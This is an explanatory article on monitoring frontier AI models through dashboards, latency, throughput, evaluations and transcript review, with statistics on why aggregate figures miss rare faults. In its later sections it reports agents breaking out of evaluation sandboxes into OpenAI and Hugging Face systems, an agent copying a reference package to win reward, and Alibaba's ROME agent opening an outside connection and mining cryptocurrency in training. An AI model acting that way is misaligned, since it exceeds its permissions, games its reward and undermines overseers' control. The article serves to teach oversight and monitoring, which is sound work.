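# Monitoring a frontier AI model during testing and launch: dashboards, latency and throughput, and the decision to ship

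## What developers watch when a model is tested or launched

Monitoring a frontier AI model means measuring the model and the computers that run it while its developer tests it or releases it to the public. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day, at present large language models, which read and write text and can also operate software for a user. Monitoring shows the people on duty whether the service is running and fast enough. It should also show them whether the answers are good and whether the model is doing things nobody asked for, though this is harder to measure.

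Much of the practice comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large online services running, which Google described in a book and a companion workbook. The book's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines monitoring as collecting, processing and displaying real-time quantitative data about a system, such as query counts, error counts and the time each query takes. Telemetry is the engineering term for measurements that a running system reports automatically. Monitoring language models requires some extra vocabulary because the models produce answers piece by piece and the amount of work varies enormously between requests.

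### The path of one request

Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary. Software at the developer's data centre splits the text into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and generates, such as short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. The request then waits in a queue until a scheduler finds room for it on the processors.

The next stage is prefill, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that prefill also builds the key-value cache (KV cache), which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every later step. The model then decodes, generating one token at a time and using each as input for the next. It stops when it produces an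 end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit, so the exact length of the output isn't known in advance.

The computation a request needs depends heavily on what the user sends. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32,000-token prompt takes four times the prefill computation of a 16,000-token prompt. The paper also compares published records of real traffic. On a coding service in Microsoft's Azure cloud, the median prompt was 1,928 tokens and the median output was 8. For conversation on Azure, the medians were 928 and 41. The chat service Kimi had a median prompt of 6,345 tokens, and 1% of its prompts exceeded 61,000 tokens.

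Three measures follow from this path. They depend on the time in the queue (*T*<sub>s</sub>), the prefill time (*T*<sub>p</sub>), the decoding time (*T*<sub>d</sub>) and the number of tokens the model decodes (*N*<sub>d</sub>).

- Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait from sending a request to receiving the first piece of output: *T*<sub>s</sub> + *T*<sub>p</sub>.
- Time per output token (TPOT) is the average time between successive pieces once output has begun: *T*<sub>d</sub> / *N*<sub>d</sub>.
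- End-to-end latency is the time to the last token: *T*<sub>s</sub> + *T*<sub>p</sub> + *T*<sub>d</sub>.

If the contract waits 0.2 seconds in the queue, prefill takes 0.4 seconds, and decoding 300 tokens takes 6 seconds, then TTFT is 0.6 seconds, TPOT is 20 milliseconds, and end-to-end latency is 6.6 seconds. The model decodes 50 tokens a second, while Agrawal and colleagues put typical reading speed at 6 tokens a second. These figures leave out network time, which adds to the user's wait but does not show up on a server-side timer.

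TPOT is an average, so a reply that freezes for three seconds halfway and then speeds up can have the same TPOT as a smooth one. Some teams therefore also record each gap between tokens. Agrawal and colleagues call each gap the "time between tokens", but *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for the average, so anyone reading an unfamiliar dashboard has to check which one a label means.

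Reasoning models complicate time to first token (TTFT) because they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and commercial services often hide it from the user. The first token may arrive in half a second, but the user may not see a word until a minute later. Li and colleagues therefore measure the time to first *visible* token. In their tests on openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, harder tasks increased running time far more for reasoning models than for their ordinary counterparts, so slower replies may be due to harder questions rather than a fault.

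Many requests also involve tool calls. A tool call is output in which the model requests an action from other software, such as searching the web, running code or changing a file. The serving system carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A programming task can repeat this loop dozens of times before the user gets a reply. Each round has its own TTFT, and the total wait includes the time the tools take. For certain training and evaluation tasks, OpenAI runs these actions in sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that restrict what code a model can run and what its actions can affect.

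### From one request to a whole service

Throughput is the number of requests, or of tokens, that a service processes per second. Operators want it high because processors are expensive. They usually raise it by processing more requests together in a batch, but that can make individual users wait longer. Li and colleagues found that larger batches raised tokens per second and left accuracy unchanged, but increased the average time to the first visible token.

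Goodput counts only the part of throughput that meets the stated latency targets. A system that completes 100 requests a second, 93 of them on time, has a goodput of 93 requests a second. Agrawal and colleagues use a similar measure, capacity, which is the highest load a system can sustain within its latency targets. They report that throughput gains in earlier research often failed to appear in practice, because the systems achieved them only under conditions where the slowest requests were unacceptably slow.

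Engineers prefer percentiles to averages because an average can hide the slowest requests. Half of all requests take no longer than the 50th percentile latency (p50, the median), and 99% take no longer than the 99th (p99). In an example from Google, a web service has an average latency of 100 milliseconds although 1% of its requests take 5 seconds. Those slow requests account for 50 of the 100 milliseconds, but the average alone doesn't show this. On a dashboard, p50 represents the typical experience and p99 a plausible bad one.

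A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for such a measurement, for instance a p99 TTFT under two seconds. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of the SRE book, advises teams to state how they measure the figure and under what conditions the target holds, and to set separate targets for users with different needs, such as a chat user and a company that processes documents overnight. It also advises teams to set an error budget, a rate at which the service may miss its targets, rather than require the service to meet them all the time. The remaining budget is one factor in deciding when to release something new.

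Google's SRE book recommends measuring latency, traffic, errors and saturation if a team can measure only four things about a user-facing service. It calls these the "four golden signals".

*Latency* is the time a request takes. Teams should track it separately for successful and failed requests, since requests that fail immediately lower the overall figure and make the system look faster than it is.

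*Traffic* is the demand on the system. For a language model, it should be measured in tokens per second as well as requests per second, because prompts vary greatly in length.

*Saturation* is how full the system is, especially the resource that will run out first. For language models, that is often the memory for the KV cache. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models' use of this memory swung between 3% and 70% in extreme cases, while ordinary models typically stayed below 3%. Many systems slow down well before they are full, so a team needs a utilisation target below 100%.

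*Errors* are requests that fail. Some return an error code. Others fail by policy, such as a reply that takes longer than the one second the team promised. Google also counts implicit failures, in which the server returns a success code with the wrong content. This is a fairly narrow category in a conventional web service, but a language model can give a fluent, false answer to almost any question while the server reports success. According to Google, only end-to-end tests of the system can detect wrong content. In its chapter on objectives, Google adds that correctness is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility, so someone else has to monitor it.

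### Metrics, logs, transcripts, dashboards and alerts

Telemetry includes metrics and logs. Metrics are numbers that a system reports at regular intervals. Logs are records of individual events, which the system adds to but never rewrites. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter of the companion workbook, explains that metrics arrive almost at once but carry little detail, while logs carry a lot of detail but arrive with some delay. Google therefore usually bases its dashboards and alerts on metrics, and its engineers use logs to find the cause of a problem.

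AI developers also have transcripts, which are much bulkier than the other records. Each transcript is the full account of one session, with its prompts, visible reasoning, outputs and tool calls. A transcript does not fit on a graph, but the workbook recommends a method for rare events in logs that also works well here, which is to count the events and set an alert on the count. If a person, or a second AI model that reads transcripts, flags a session as suspicious, the number of flags can appear on the same screen as the latency figures, though its reliability depends on how well the transcripts are read.

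A dashboard is a prebuilt page that summarises a service's most important metrics. It should also show which versions of the software and its settings are in use, because a recent change is an obvious possible cause when something breaks. Different people need different dashboards, and managers may want different figures from engineers. According to the workbook, data more than four or five minutes old can significantly slow the response to an incident.

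Google reports that its reliability teams carefully avoid any arrangement in which someone must watch a screen for problems. They rely on alerts, which are notifications that a monitoring system sends to a person. Depending on the severity of the problem, an alert may open a ticket for someone to handle during working hours, send an email, or page the on-call responder, the person on duty who must judge the alert and act on it. A low error rate that lasts more than an hour may warrant a ticket, and an error rate of 100% is an emergency.

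### Three kinds of signal

During a launch, a team watches three kinds of signals. Service signals measure the system's speed, load, failures and spare capacity. Quality signals measure how well the model scores on evaluations (fixed sets of test tasks) and how much users like its answers. Behaviour signals show what the model writes and does, and come from transcripts and records of its actions.

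The table shows how a dashboard for the launch of a new model version might combine them. Every figure in it is invented.

| Signal | Reading | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Service** | | |
| Version and share of traffic | New version, 5% | What has changed, and for how many users? |
| Requests per second | 1,240 | How much demand is there? |
| TTFT, p50 / p99 | 0.6 s / 1.8 s (target: p99 under 2 s) | How long do users wait for a reply to start? |
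| TPOT, p50 / p99 | 20 ms / 48 ms (target: p99 under 50 ms) | How fast does the text arrive after that? |
| Goodput, requests per second | 1,222 | How much of the demand does the service meet on time? |
| Error rate | 0.3% | How many requests fail openly? |
| KV cache memory in use | 71% | How much room is left? |
| **Quality** | | |
| Score on a fixed set of test tasks | 87.9% (old version: 88.1%) | Does the new version answer as well as the old one? |
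| Negative ratings per 1,000 replies | 14 (old version: 13) | Are users less satisfied? |
| **Behaviour** | | |
| Transcripts flagged for review | 6 of 40,000 | Has the model done something it should not have? |

The quality of a model's answers can fall while the service itself runs normally, as happened at Anthropic. When users complained that the answers of its model Claude had worsened, the company immediately confirmed that its API (the interface through which other software uses the model) and its inference layer (the part of the system that runs the model) were unaffected. The users were still right, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced their complaints to three separate changes that affected its coding tool and two related products.

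A model can also score well while behaving badly, and developers who look only at the score can miss this. While investigating a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a software package had gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

### Public launches and test runs

During a public launch, reliability engineers usually monitor service metrics and respond to alerts, product staff follow complaints and ratings, and researchers compare evaluation scores with those of the previous version. Poor answers can trigger the same formal process as an outage. In September 2025, Anthropic listed an incident titled *Model output quality* on its public status page and updated it through investigation, monitoring and resolution. The company then published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a technical report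 on three bugs that had intermittently degraded Claude's responses.

A test run is a training or evaluation run inside the developer's own systems, before or apart from public release, so there are no customers to report problems. The researchers who started it usually follow its scores and progress, and infrastructure engineers look after the machines. Safety staff look for behaviour that departs from the task, and security staff look for signs of intrusion, including by the model. Safety and security staff also monitor employees' everyday use of AI inside the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many while staff were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. The company escalated these conversations to members of its safety oversight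 and security incident teams.

A test run may be no safer than a public release, even though the public has no access to it, because developers may switch off safeguards that their public products have. OpenAI did so in cybersecurity evaluations it ran in July 2026. It said the evaluations were meant to establish what the models could do and therefore which safeguards a public release would need. Developers learn little about a model's ability to carry out dangerous requests if it refuses them. During the evaluations, the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An alert from OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring on 19 July set off the investigation that uncovered this activity. The events did not affect the functionality or availability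 of OpenAI's products, so a dashboard for the public service would have shown nothing unusual.

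## What latency and throughput reveal about behaviour

Latency and throughput depend on both the model's behaviour and the machines that run it. A response takes longer when the model writes more or calls more tools, but also when the server is overloaded. To tell these causes apart, a team has to measure under realistic conditions and break down the total time by stage.

### Load tests

Before a launch, engineers usually run load tests, in which a program sends artificial requests to the service to show how it handles demand. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives four rules for these tests.

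A load-testing program should keep sending requests at the planned rate even when the system slows down. In some programs, each simulated user waits for a reply before sending the next request. With 100 simulated users and 2-second replies, the service receives 50 requests a second. If replies slow to 4 seconds, it receives only 25. This drop in load makes the slowest requests appear faster than they would be after a real launch, when new users keep arriving however slow the service is.

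The requests should also have realistic lengths, because long prompts and long answers strain different parts of the system. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuning a system for one kind of workload cut its performance on another by up to half.

Engineers should wait until the system reaches a steady state before measuring. In the first few minutes the KV cache still has free space, so the system never has to interrupt one request to make room for another. Liu calls results from this period "honeymoon numbers".

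Finally, the results should include high percentiles such as p99, since service-level objectives usually apply to them. Agrawal and colleagues add that p99 is not enough by itself. When they compared two serving systems on summarising research papers, one had shorter delays at p99 but longer delays around p90, so which system looked better depended on the percentile.

Liu's paper is a draft, and Liu has not yet taken the planned measurements. The rules are based on earlier research and working experience, and the rule about steady load comes from older studies of conventional web systems.

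### Averages and fixed thresholds

Even with good test conditions, an average such as time per output token (TPOT) can hide a stall. If a 400-token reply at 25 milliseconds a token freezes for 2 seconds halfway through, its TPOT rises to only 30 milliseconds, well within a target of 50.

Dividing total response time by the number of tokens can also hide a long wait at the start. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two requests that each wait 10 seconds in the queue and then receive tokens every 20 milliseconds. One reply has 10 tokens and the other has 1,000. The average is 1.02 seconds per token for the short reply and 0.03 for the long one, although both users waited 10 seconds for anything to appear.

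In *LatencyPrism*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a monitoring system that Alibaba Cloud has run on thousands of processors for more than six months. They report that, in a working service, conventional dashboards could look normal while users were experiencing stalls. Some monitoring tools also lagged by minutes, so by the time an alert arrived, the slow request had finished and the evidence of its cause was gone.

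A fixed threshold on total latency doesn't solve this, because normal replies vary so much in length. At 25 milliseconds a token, a 1,000-token reply takes about 25 seconds and a 100-token reply about 2.5 seconds. An alert set at 20 seconds would fire for the long reply when nothing is wrong, but not for the short reply even if the system became four times slower. Lowering the threshold would catch the slow short reply but flood the on-call responder with false alarms.

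LatencyPrism predicts how long each decoding step should take and compares that with the actual time. It bases the prediction on past normal operation, using the number of requests the processors are handling together and how much text those requests contain. It then averages the excess time across recent steps and raises an alert when the average is roughly three standard deviations above its normal level. The method covers only decoding because prefill times varied too much to predict. Even prompts of the same length took different times, depending on how much of each prompt was already in the cache.

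In tests, LatencyPrism achieved an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alerts that were correct with the share of faults that the system caught. The engineers created the faults, for instance by slowing the processors or saturating the connections between them. A simpler version, which allowed a fixed margin of 15% over the predicted time, scored slightly higher on the same faults. The faults were therefore probably easy to spot, and the result is little evidence of how well LatencyPrism catches subtle ones. LatencyPrism may also miss a fault that was present from the start, because it would learn the slow times as normal.

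### Splitting the total time

When replies take longer than before, a simple equation helps to find the reason:

latency = TTFT + TPOT × (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of output tokens, including any reasoning that the service hides from the user. The equation subtracts 1 because the time to first token (TTFT) already includes the time for the first token.

Suppose TTFT is 0.6 seconds, TPOT is 25 milliseconds and the reply has 400 tokens. The 399 tokens after the first take just under 10 seconds, so the latency is 10.6 seconds. If latency then rises to 14.6 seconds while TTFT stays the same, the model may be writing 560 tokens at the old speed or the usual 400 at 35 milliseconds each. Longer answers suggest a change in the model, its instructions or the questions people ask. A higher TPOT suggests a problem with the processors or the software that runs the model.

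Little's law, a queueing theory result that John Little proved in 1961, connects these times to the load on the system. The average number of requests in progress equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. The law holds over any long period in which the system finishes requests as fast as they arrive. At 50 requests a second, a rise in average latency from 10.6 to 14.6 seconds increases the average number in progress from 530 to 730.

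| | Normal | Longer answers | Slower system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTFT | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Output tokens per reply | 400 | 560 | 400 |
| TPOT | 25 ms | 25 ms | 35 ms |
| Latency | 10.6 s | 14.6 s | 14.6 s |
| Requests arriving per second | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Requests in progress | 530 | 730 | 730 |
| Output tokens per second | 20,000 | 28,000 | 20,000 |

Request throughput stays at 50 a second in every column, so a team that graphs only requests would see no change. Token throughput rises by 40% when the answers get longer but doesn't change when the system gets slower.

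The extra requests in progress also need memory. If the KV cache was 71% full with 530 requests, 730 requests of the same size would fill about 98% of it. New requests would soon have to queue, and TTFT would rise, even though the problem began with decoding. How many requests fit depends heavily on how engineers divide the model among the processors. Liu calculates that 16 processors running one large model could hold about 70 requests of 8,000 tokens at once under one arrangement and about 644 under another.

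In practice the causes overlap, because longer answers and fuller batches also tend to raise TPOT. The processors have to read stored data for all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Teams should also apply the equation to individual requests before averaging, because average TPOT multiplied by average length underestimates average latency if the longest replies are also the slowest per token.

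A detector such as LatencyPrism would classify the 560-token replies as normal, because the extra tokens account for the extra time. This is what an engineer looking for a faulty processor needs, but a safety researcher may want to know why the model began to write more. To investigate this, the team has to graph output length separately from latency, by model version and type of task.

For a model that uses tools, the equation applies to each round separately. Suppose the model spreads the same 400 tokens over five rounds of 80, with four tool calls of 1.5 seconds between them. The rounds take 12.9 seconds and the tool calls take 6, for a total of 18.9 seconds. TTFT, TPOT and the total number of tokens are unchanged, so the extra time is due only to the number of tool calls.

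### Patterns and what to check next

Many changes in volume can have either a harmless or a worrying explanation. The table lists five such changes, each with a check that can help tell the two explanations apart.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer outputs | Users ask harder questions, or a new version is wordier | The model repeats itself or carries on beyond the task | Compare lengths for the same tasks on both versions, then read the longest transcripts |
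| More tool calls | Tasks involve more files, or a tool returns incomplete results | The model is stuck in a loop or is trying things nobody asked for | Count calls by tool and by target, then read the sessions with the most |
| Retries | A network fault makes users' software resend requests | Retries overload a slow service, or the model keeps attempting an action that a control blocks | Separate resent requests from the model's own repeated actions, and look at the errors |
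| Cache misses | People return after a break, or a new version starts with an empty cache | A bug changes or deletes part of the conversation on every turn | Compare the text sent on successive turns of one session |
| Unexpected outbound traffic | Software is downloading an update, or a network rule is wrong | An intruder or the model itself is contacting outside systems | Match the times of the traffic with tool calls in the transcripts |

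All five checks end with records of individual sessions, because the totals alone cannot separate the explanations.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Long outputs and cache misses both played a part in the decline of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users had complained of worse answers for more than a month when Anthropic published its account on 23 April 2026. Three changes led to the complaints. Anthropic had made two of them to reduce latency and the third to make the model less wordy.

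In February, Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the reasoning effort set to high, which lets the model think for longer before it acts. Some users found that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company added notices telling people they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

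Lower effort means fewer reasoning tokens and a smaller *N*, so a latency graph would have shown the change as an improvement. Anthropic had measured the loss in quality beforehand but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

The second change, on 26 March, concerned people who returned to a session after a break. Claude Code caches the conversation so that the service doesn't have to process all of it again with every message. After a period of inactivity the service deletes the cached copy, so the next message is a cache miss and the service must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. A user with 900,000 tokens of conversation who paused for an hour could use up a significant part of their usage allowance with a single message.

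Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting the model's older reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which left less text to process. The software should have done this once, when the user returned, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session and keep only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept editing files and calling tools without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

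The bug also increased processing, which the change was meant to reduce. Each deletion altered the conversation, so successive messages missed the cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints from users that their allowances were running out faster than expected. A graph of cache misses in resumed sessions could have pointed towards the fault, but it would not have shown that the model was losing its reasoning. Someone could discover that only by comparing what the software sent from one turn to the next.

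The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

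Some users often work in resumed sessions, which Anthropic describes as a "corner case". Simon Willison, a software developer who uses Claude Code heavily, wrote on his blog that he had 11 such sessions open that day, after closing dozens of others. He estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test suite of mostly new sessions would have missed much of his work.

The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model was wordy, and this made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations Anthropic had chosen. During the investigation, the company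 ran a wider set and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure their effects. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

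Some users doubted the company's explanation. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and used latency as an excuse. Anthropic's account does not settle this, since processing fewer tokens saves both time and money. Another user claimed that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after the company said it had withdrawn them.

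InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it straight away. Anthropic has not confirmed all of her claims, but they are consistent with the faults it described. Her audit also suggests that a team can count how often the model reads files before it edits them, and graph that ratio alongside speed. This would show more about the model's behaviour than latency does, and would take less work than reading every transcript.

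Anthropic said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

### What timing and traffic reveal about content

Security researchers have also studied how much an outsider can learn about a conversation from encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the words, but an observer can still record the timing and size of each piece of data. Most chat services send a reply as the model generates it, so the timing of the traffic reflects the pace of generation. Some also use techniques that generate predictable text faster than unpredictable text, which makes the speed depend on the content.

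In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such traffic reveals the subject of a question. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to recognise the traffic from the money laundering questions. On a scale where guessing scores about 50% and perfect recognition scores 100%, the best results were above 98% for 17 of the 28 models.

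Classifiers that used only the size of the data typically scored about 97%, while those that used only timing scored about 70%. Latency therefore revealed something about content, but much less than the headline result suggests. The experiment covered only one sensitive subject and used single questions rather than long conversations. After the researchers warned the companies, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random amounts of filler to streamed replies. In a test on one model, this reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%.

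An observer can also use traffic to identify the model that wrote a reply. An earlier study, *LLMs Have Rhythm*, did this using the time between tokens. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested the idea on a larger scale, with 60,000 exchanges involving ten openly available models. Their classifier used timing, size and direction, and named the right model 97.7% of the time. It also identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy. They explain that the model affects how a reply streams, while the kind of request affects how much the model writes and for how long. These effects correspond to TPOT and *N*, respectively, in the latency equation.

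Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, leave further traces because they alternate between model calls and actions. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded groups of agents working together and identified, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task they were doing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced the AgentPrint method, which, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), could identify individual agents with an F1 score of 0.866. *ANT* (2026) offers a dataset of agents' network traffic, labelled with what each agent was doing, so that researchers can test whether companies could use such traffic defensively, to audit their agents without reading users' private text.

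These results depend on knowing in advance what to look for. Pouryousef and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled examples of every model and task it might be given, and its output was always one of those. A team testing a new model can't label examples of misbehaviour it hasn't yet seen. Traffic can suggest that an agent has switched from writing code to something else, but the team would still have to find out what.

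### The ROME agent

ROME is an agent model built at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how the model learned by attempting tasks in sandboxes and receiving rewards for success. Early one morning, the company's cloud firewall, which controls traffic between its servers and other networks, reported a burst of violations by the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing long calculations.

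The team at first treated the firewall alerts as an ordinary security incident, caused by either a wrong network setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The engineers then compared the times of the alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code, and the engineers found in the logs of those episodes that the model itself had started the actions that caused the traffic.

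In one case the model had opened a connection through which an outside computer could reach the server. In others it had used the training processors to mine cryptocurrency. According to the report, these actions were neither requested nor required for any task. The mining took computing power away from training and raised costs, so it might also have appeared as a drop in training throughput. The team says it first noticed the behaviour through security monitoring, not the graphs of training progress.

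Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to a wider public, but it relies on the team's own account. *Let It Flow* gives no figure for how often the behaviour occurred and includes no transcripts of the episodes, so outsiders have little evidence to check its interpretation against. The sequence of checks is still useful. The team learned from the firewall that something was wrong, used the matching times to narrow the search to a few episodes, and identified the model as the source from the logs.

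### When the timing is normal

The ROME team had something to investigate because the model's actions produced traffic that the firewall didn't allow. A wrong answer usually produces no such traffic. Suppose two users ask for a summary of the same contract, and each receives 400 tokens at 25 milliseconds a token after a wait of 0.6 seconds. One summary gives the correct notice period of 90 days and the other gives 30. Both take 10.6 seconds, put the same load on the processors and count equally towards goodput.

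Developers can detect some changes that don't affect speed by measuring the output itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that tracks the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it might write, and that detected a change as small as a single step of additional training. Such a test can show that a model has changed, but not whether its answers have become better or worse. Timing also cannot separate a harmful answer from a harmless one, because instructions for making a poison can have the same number of tokens as a recipe for soup, and the model can produce them at the same speed.

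## Why aggregate figures miss unexpected behaviour

Test scores and counts of bad replies measure a model's output directly, so they can show changes that have no effect on speed. But they still aggregate many requests, so they can stay steady while the model gets much worse for some users. The main causes are faults that affect too few requests to move the average, changes in the mix of users, behaviour too rare to appear in a test, and a team measuring the wrong thing.

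### Dilution

If a fault lowers the quality score of 1% of replies by 30 points on a 100-point scale, the average over all replies falls by only 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points.

Most tests are too small to detect this fall. A test contains only a sample of the questions people might ask, so its score varies by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) for a test of *N* questions that a model answers correctly with probability *p*. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, it is about 1.3 points, more than four times the size of the fall. If each version answered its own set of questions, a team would need about 280,000 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed.

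The team needs fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting only the questions that just one version answers correctly. If the versions are equally good, each should get about half of these right. The standard error of the difference in scores is then roughly √(*f*/*N*), where *f* is the share of questions on which the results differ. If 10% differ, the team needs about 87,000 questions instead of 280,000.

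Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried this on open models that engineers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. With 25,282 questions, the method clearly detected a 0.79-point fall in one model's score. They also report detecting a 0.3-point fall in a larger model, but the evidence is weaker. They ran three statistical tests and flagged a model if any one of them reached the 5% level, which can give false alarms up to 15% of the time. For the larger model, two of the three tests reached that level, neither by a wide margin.

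In these experiments, the compressed model answered every question. If a fault affects only 1% of requests on a live service, it will affect about 10 of 1,000 test questions, and a 30-point drop in accuracy on those 10 will add three wrong answers. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning an unchanged model altered 1.3% of its results, or 13 in 1,000, so three more wrong answers would not stand out.

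Dilution can also hide deliberate changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how a company could make a model substitution harder to detect by mixing replies from a cheaper model with those from the model it claims to offer.

Service figures have the same weakness. On OpenAI's public status site, *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex* notes that availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ. If a model that handles 2% of requests fails completely, overall availability is still 98%.

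### A changing mix of users

An average can also rise while every group of users gets worse results. For example, a new version could be worse at both everyday questions and programming, but the average could still rise if the launch attracts many people with everyday questions, which are easier.

| | Share of requests before | Success rate before | Share of requests after | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
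| Everyday questions | 50% | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Programming | 50% | 60% | 20% | 57% |
| All requests | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81.8% |

The overall success rate rises by 6.8 points because easy requests now make up more of the total. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To remove the effect, a team can apply the new success rates to the old mix of requests, which gives 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 57% = 72.5%, a fall of 2.5 points. The team can do this only if it recorded which group each request belonged to.

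Launches are especially likely to cause this problem because publicity brings in new kinds of users. Programmers who give up on the new version also raise its average by leaving.

*Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that a service may switch between copies of a model, numerical formats, processing software and routing rules over time. Two scores from the same service on different days may therefore come from different combinations of these.

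### Rare events

If a model does nothing wrong in 10,000 trials, its rate of bad behaviour may still be above zero. When the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence and call this the rule of three. For 10,000 trials the limit is 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 cases a day at 10 million requests a day.

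The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Asking 100 questions 100 times each also gives 10,000 trials, but those trials provide little evidence about how the model answers other questions.

Comparing the rates of two versions takes more data. The number of requests needed per version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)²

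where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the old and new rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a team needs about 23,500 requests per version. If both rates are 100 times lower, it needs about 2.35 million.

A service that handles 62 requests a second processes 23,500 in just over six minutes. Judging whether each reply is an example of the behaviour is harder, because a person or another model has to read it.

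Before launch, the developer has no public traffic to count and must generate every reply itself. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring a one-in-100,000 event directly takes around a million samples. They also cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million event would happen about 2,500 times a day.

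### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Researchers have tried to estimate how likely rare behaviour is without generating so many replies. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Researchers can often calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which gives them some information even about queries that have never produced the behaviour in a test.

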